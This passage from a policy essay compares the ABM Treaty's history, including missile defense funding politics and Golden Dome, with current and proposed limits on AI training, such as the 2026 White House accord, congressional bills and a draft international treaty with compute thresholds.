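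Missile defense still faced budget cuts after deployment. Spires (2005), in *War costs could cut missile projects*, reported that Rumsfeld's office proposed in early 2005 to cut $1 billion from the program to help pay for the war in Iraq, and that experts thought this could eliminate 600 to 1,000 jobs in Huntsville. The Republican administration reduced the budget to $8.8 billion for fiscal 2006, against the interests of Huntsville, the city most dependent on the program.

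The program continued under President Barack Obama, a Democrat, and by 2012 the United States had 30 ground-based interceptors and 23 Navy ships equipped for missile defense. The ABM Treaty allowed ships to defend against shorter-range missiles, but it would have stopped the Navy from giving them a role against intercontinental ones and from sharing that technology with Japan. Alison Fortier, a Lockheed Martin vice president, therefore overstated the treaty's effect when she said at the Heritage event that there would have been no such ships under it.

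### Golden Dome

In 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan for a layered defense of the whole country. Bush had promised protection against "limited missile attacks," mainly from small hostile states. Golden Dome's supporters in the Senate want it to counter the growing arsenals of China and Russia, according to *Sullivan Joins President Trump for Golden Dome Missile Defense Announcement*, from Senator Sullivan's office.

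Three Republicans from the Armed Services Committee stood with Trump at the White House: Dan Sullivan of Alaska, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Jim Banks of Indiana. Alaska has the interceptors at Fort Greely, and North Dakota had the Safeguard site. The Alabama Daily News' *Tuberville touts Huntsville’s connection to Golden Dome* reported that Sullivan and Cramer then introduced a bill to authorize more than $23 billion for Golden Dome.

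Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican on the same committee, joined them to promote Huntsville. He said there was no better place to design, build and operate the system, citing more than 500 defense contractors in northern Alabama, Blue Origin's plant in Huntsville and United Launch Alliance's in Decatur, according to 256 Today's *Tuberville boosts Redstone Arsenal, Huntsville area to build and operate Golden Dome*. He was still campaigning for the city in December, when the Alabama Gazette's *Tuberville Says Huntsville Is Poised to Lead America's Next Era* (2025) reported that he was proud to have sought "a key role" for it since June.

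In September 2025 Trump announced that U.S. Space Command would move its headquarters to Huntsville, after a campaign by Alabama's whole delegation. The Alabama Political Reporter (2025) noted that several speakers at the announcement also mentioned Golden Dome, which could bring the area more jobs. Space Command is not part of the Golden Dome program, but its arrival adds another employer with a mission close to missile defense.

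Local interest is easier to see here than it was in 2001 because the senators advertise it, but its influence is no easier to measure. Sullivan, Cramer and Tuberville all belong to the president's party, and each might have supported his plan without a base or contractor in his state. In the Safeguard votes of 1969, some senators opposed sites in their own states, which at least let observers distinguish the effects of party, ideology and local benefit.

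The Senate bill's full title refers to "Ground and Orbital Launched" defenses. Article V of the ABM Treaty barred the United States from testing an interceptor in orbit, and in 1987 Congress would have refused to fund such a test.

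## What the case suggests for limits on AI

The ABM Treaty bound two governments to limits on numbers, places and technologies. As of December 2026, no AI agreement does anything similar. The United States has a page of voluntary promises from six companies, several draft bills and a few first steps with China. A comparison with the ABM Treaty must therefore rely partly on proposed agreements. One treaty's history can suggest weaknesses in these proposals, but it cannot show which would fail.

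### The limits that exist in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord asks for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

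The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. By December 31, each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December hiring deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

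Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

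Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined his own legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and govern how fast the most advanced models develop. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

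The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments have also talked of "joint guardrails," a phrase that does not commit either of them to anything specific. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it would not limit what either country may build, just as the Standing Consultative Commission would not have limited missile defenses without the rest of the ABM Treaty.

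### A draft treaty with numbers in it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement that can be compared with the ABM Treaty article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They concede that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign such an agreement.

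The draft limits training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, until the model performs well. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Existing models could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training per run.

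Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, with a technical body under it to do the daily work. Countries would move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement's rules on spying draw partly on the 1972 ABM Treaty's language on national technical means.

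### Work left free below the threshold

The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, and the Army's missile defense office, test range and engineers survived on the work that remained legal. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also allow some AI work. Under Article IV, anyone could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval." Article VIII encourages research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. Companies could also keep selling access to existing models run in monitored data centers.

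But the draft restricts research itself, which the negotiators of 1972 did not attempt. Countries would have to control or prohibit work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on designing better AI chips. The argument for this is that progress would otherwise come from better methods instead of larger computers.

They propose to verify this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. They think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they admit that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Satellites could not see inside laboratories in 1972, and inspectors would have similar trouble detecting a small group that kept its work secret.

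The draft also has an exemption that could work as theater missile defense did under the ABM Treaty. The technical body could authorize "specific carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, including training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that wanted to keep a large training team together would have good reason to describe its next project as medical, and the description might be honest. THAAD was a real defense against shorter-range missiles, and it also kept Lockheed and Huntsville in practice building interceptors.

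### Definitions and new methods

Abraham Sofaer based his case for the broad reading of the ABM Treaty on the words "currently consisting of." Scher and colleagues avoid similar ambiguity by defining a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and introducing their list of examples with "including," the word that Irish thought would have made the treaty clearer.

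Their definition has a different weakness because it depends on a change in the parameters. Engineers can improve a finished model's results without changing its parameters, for example by giving it better instructions or more computing time for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that use extra computing in this way. Under the draft, the technical body would watch for such gains and could restrict research on them, but the ceiling on training would not apply.

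A company could also argue as the Pentagon did about the Airborne Optical Adjunct, a Boeing 767 that it described as less than an ABM component. Article IV sets its limits for each training run and has no rule for counting a model that a company improves in many separate runs, each just below a threshold. Article VIII forbids research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits, so the company would have to give another reason for dividing the work. Engineers can usually find a technical reason to do so.

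Even the word "superintelligence" could cause trouble. In the draft it means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence" and asked Congress to put the term into law, Basu reports. An American statute to carry out a ban on superintelligence would therefore have to make clear that it did not cover ordinary AI such as spelling checkers. Clarifying the term is easy during drafting, as defining "strategic" would have been in the ABM Treaty, but much harder once companies have an interest in the definition.

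### How better algorithms overtake a limit

Suppose governments adopt only the limits on training and leave researchers free to improve their methods. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a model needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the agreement begins, nobody may train it, because that is a hundred times the ceiling.

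Better algorithms then reduce the computation needed for a model of the same ability. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. After *t* years the model needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP, which falls to the ceiling of 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. From then on a company can ask the inspectors to approve it. After 8.4 years the model needs 10²² FLOP, and the company no longer has to ask for approval. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week.

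The rate is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold by identifying newer models that matched older ones with less computation. Its individual results ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and its authors considered the method quite unreliable.

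| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 2.0 | 4.0 |
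| 60-fold | *The Closing Window*, high end | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, since small, unmonitored groups of chips might catch up more slowly than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the total improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only twentyfold. The same paper found that 72 percent of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from a single design change, the switch to the transformer. When progress comes in jumps, regulators could set a limit based on the average rate and find it obsolete a few months later.

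Scher and colleagues expect all this, which is why they want to restrict research and let officials change the thresholds. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each member of the council has a veto. Scher and colleagues value this need for consensus because it protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. But a fixed limit grows weaker as algorithms improve, so either country could loosen the agreement by blocking updates.

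### Who decides what the text means

The Reagan administration could announce the broad reading alone because no foreign official had to approve an American test. The draft agreement is much stronger on this point because a training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American government lawyer could still reinterpret Article IV, but the Chinese inspector could refuse to approve the run.

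Disputes outside the monitored buildings would be harder to settle. The Executive Council would rule on violations, and any "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site would need its approval. Scher and colleagues would require the council to decide by consensus. With only the United States and China as members, either could apparently block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own territory. The council might then have little more authority than the Standing Consultative Commission had, and each government would depend on its own intelligence agencies.

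The White House accord leaves interpretation almost entirely to the companies. Each will have its own internal standards and hire its own auditor, and the government has not said what would count as failing.

### Promotion and easy exit

In 1991 and 1999 Congress made a nationwide missile defense an official aim without ordering anyone to break the ABM Treaty. The US government is now promoting AI while asking for restraint. Trump backed building more data centers when he presented a voluntary AI safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). His adviser David Sacks had written a few months earlier that unnecessary regulation was "the biggest threat to innovation in America," the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported.

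Some bills would also remove limits that already exist. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, in return for the new federal power to block unsafe models. Companies can reasonably complain about following fifty sets of rules. The risk in this trade is that the state laws would stop applying at once, while the effect of the federal power would depend on each administration's willingness to use it.

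One American AI policy has already proved easy to undo. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share the results of safety tests with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, CGTN reported, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Bush, by contrast, had to wait six months to leave the ABM Treaty. A company could abandon the accord immediately, though it might face bad publicity or a quarrel with the White House.

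Scher and colleagues consider what a country could do immediately after withdrawing from an AI agreement. Article VI of their proposed agreement would let the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then withdraw. It also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country might join, acquire a chip industry and then withdraw. The ABM Treaty had no similar provisions, so contractors could keep preparing a system for Bush to deploy once the United States had withdrawn.

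### Who would gain and who would lose

The ABM Treaty cost the large missile contractors a modest part of their business, whereas the draft would take away most of what investors expect from the leading AI companies. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Under the draft, their owners could keep running them but could not train successors on that scale. Anthropic's plans for its stock offering described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Such valuations make sense only if the companies keep improving their products.

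Chip companies would also lose, because the draft restricts the development of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware firms employ around one million people, far more than SDI ever supported, though only a small share do the core technical work.

Other firms could benefit from limits. The leaders would no longer pull further ahead of companies a year or two behind them. Auditors, inspectors and makers of monitoring equipment would have new customers. The largest benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would be spread over everyone and hard to see, as it was with the ABM Treaty.

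Data centers give local communities a stake in AI, but not always a reason to support it. They bring construction work and tax revenue, but also noise and demand for power. Local ballot measures in November 2026 went against data centers. The suburban residents who fought Sentinel were in a similar position, but the Army moved its sites to thinly populated country, and developers could do the same. People can also oppose a building without opposing the technology. In 1969 half the Senate opposed deploying Safeguard, but only 11 senators voted to end the research too.

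Party and ideology explained congressional support for missile defense far better than contracts did, so this money may not decide the votes on AI either. AI has not yet divided Congress in the same way, since the bill on emergency shutdowns and the House draft on state laws both have sponsors from each party. That could change, as Basu's description of Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" suggests. Missile defense became much harder to limit after one party adopted it as a cause.

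The most striking political difference is that some AI executives are asking to be slowed down. Amodei writes that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely," although he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would delay its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions." Bell Laboratories had doubts about Safeguard, but no leading missile contractor appears to have asked Congress for a slower program.

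Such statements are hard to interpret. A law that applied to every leading developer would restrain Anthropic's competitors too, so Amodei could favor it from conviction, self-interest or both. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but an outsider cannot easily tell which of those decisions were also good business. A company would give better evidence of conviction by supporting a specific limit that hurt its own business more than its rivals'.

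Congress also cannot limit AI training by withholding money when companies pay for it out of sales and investment. In 1987 it used that power to hold SDI to the narrow reading of the treaty, by refusing to pay for other tests. From 1984 to 1989 Congress gave the Pentagon about $15.8 billion for missile defense, roughly $45 billion in today's money. OpenAI hoped to raise at least two-thirds of that in a single round, without needing a vote in Congress. SDI's supporters had to win a majority every year to continue the program, whereas with AI the people who want a limit would need to win a majority for a prohibition, a licensing requirement or controls on chips.

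### Safeguards and their costs

The table separates measures that people have already proposed or used from those inferred here from the ABM Treaty's history.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular technical reviews and emergency changes to thresholds | Scher and colleagues | Either leading country can veto a lasting change |
| Thresholds that fall every year unless both governments agree to hold them | Inference | Would eventually ban harmless work if progress slowed |
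| Minutes of the negotiations that both governments sign | Inference | Less candor and less useful vagueness |
| Legislative consent to a new interpretation | The Senate's 1988 condition on the INF Treaty | Can also block sensible repairs |
| Legislative consent to withdrawal | The House members' 2002 lawsuit | Courts may refuse to enforce it |
| Notice of more than six months | Inference | Binds a country whose rival is cheating |
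| Paid work for researchers who lose their field | Programs for former Soviet weapons scientists, which Scher and colleagues cite | Public money, possibly for many years |
| Verification jobs as a source of political support | Inference | Inspectors gain an interest in more inspection |

**Updating the thresholds.** The ABM Treaty's reviews every five years did not prevent the dispute over lasers, and the speed and range thresholds agreed in 1997 never took effect. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. If the compute needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 27 between conferences to keep the same models out of reach.

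A schedule would avoid the need for a new agreement each time. If the ceiling fell threefold every year unless both governments chose to hold it, the model in the worked example would stay a hundred times too large as long as algorithms also improved threefold a year. If they improved tenfold a year, the schedule would only delay the point at which the model became legal, from two years to about 3.8. If algorithms stopped improving, the ceiling would fall below 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years, and countries would ban runs that the draft now leaves unmonitored because they seem innocuous.

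If both delegations had signed minutes recording the Soviet negotiator's agreement that Article V covered future components, and the Senate had received them in 1972, Sofaer would have had very little basis for arguing otherwise. AI negotiators would have even more to record, since Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and many monitoring methods to later annexes.

Signed minutes would make negotiators more cautious, and some agreements are possible only because each government can describe a vague clause differently at home. The minutes might also reveal what each side knew about the other's chips. A sensible compromise would record only the agreed meaning of the main terms and keep the rest of the talks private.

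**Consent to reinterpretation and exit.** An AI treaty could borrow the Senate's 1988 condition, which held the president to the interpretation that officials had presented to senators. The events of 1997 suggest that the rule should not cover every adjustment, because 34 senators could then keep an outdated threshold in place. The Senate could instead approve a schedule for tightening the limits when it approves the treaty, and require another vote only to loosen or abandon them. Some members would object that this gives an international body too much power over American companies.

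A congressional vote on withdrawal would probably not have saved the ABM Treaty. Republicans controlled the House in December 2001, and Senate Democrats did not want to fight a popular president during a war. But a vote would have forced Bush to defend the decision in Congress, and requiring one might matter more in peacetime. It would be hard to enforce because the courts might stay out of the dispute, as they did in 2002. Congress would then need another way to pressure a president who ignored the requirement.

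A two-year notice period would have kept Bush from starting to build silos in Alaska until December 2003, and the first interceptors would probably have missed the 2004 election. But if the computation needed for a given AI model fell to a third each year, it would fall to a ninth over those two years, while the departing country was still obeying the treaty. Longer notice would therefore be most useful alongside a limit on chips, because that limit would determine how much a country could do once the period ended.

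A government that caught its rival cheating on a treaty limiting AI would not agree to wait two years before withdrawing. Negotiators would have to allow faster withdrawal after a proven violation, and a government that wanted to leave anyway would then look for a violation. Someone other than the withdrawing country would have to judge the proof, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not accept that in the ABM Treaty in 1972.

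Hardly anyone earned a living from the ABM Treaty, but an AI agreement could employ many more people in verification. Scher and colleagues want inspectors, cameras and sensors at declared data centers, and engineers to develop better ways to check what chips are doing. For comparison, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

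The proposed jobs are meant for detecting violations and keeping experts away from forbidden research. Pierson's theory of policy feedback suggests that the people who held them might also defend the agreement politically, but the ABM record gives reason to expect only a small effect. Huntsville had a far larger stake in missile defense than any group of inspectors is likely to have in an AI treaty, yet it could not stop Congress from cutting THAAD's budget for fiscal 1999 or the Bush administration from reducing the total missile defense budget for fiscal 2006.

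It also matters who pays the inspectors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, who has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. Scher and colleagues propose funding the technical body with contributions from the governments on the Executive Council. The inspectors would then be independent of the companies but dependent on the American and Chinese budgets. Congress would regain some of the financial control it had over SDI, but a majority hostile to the agreement could use that control to stop funding the inspectors.
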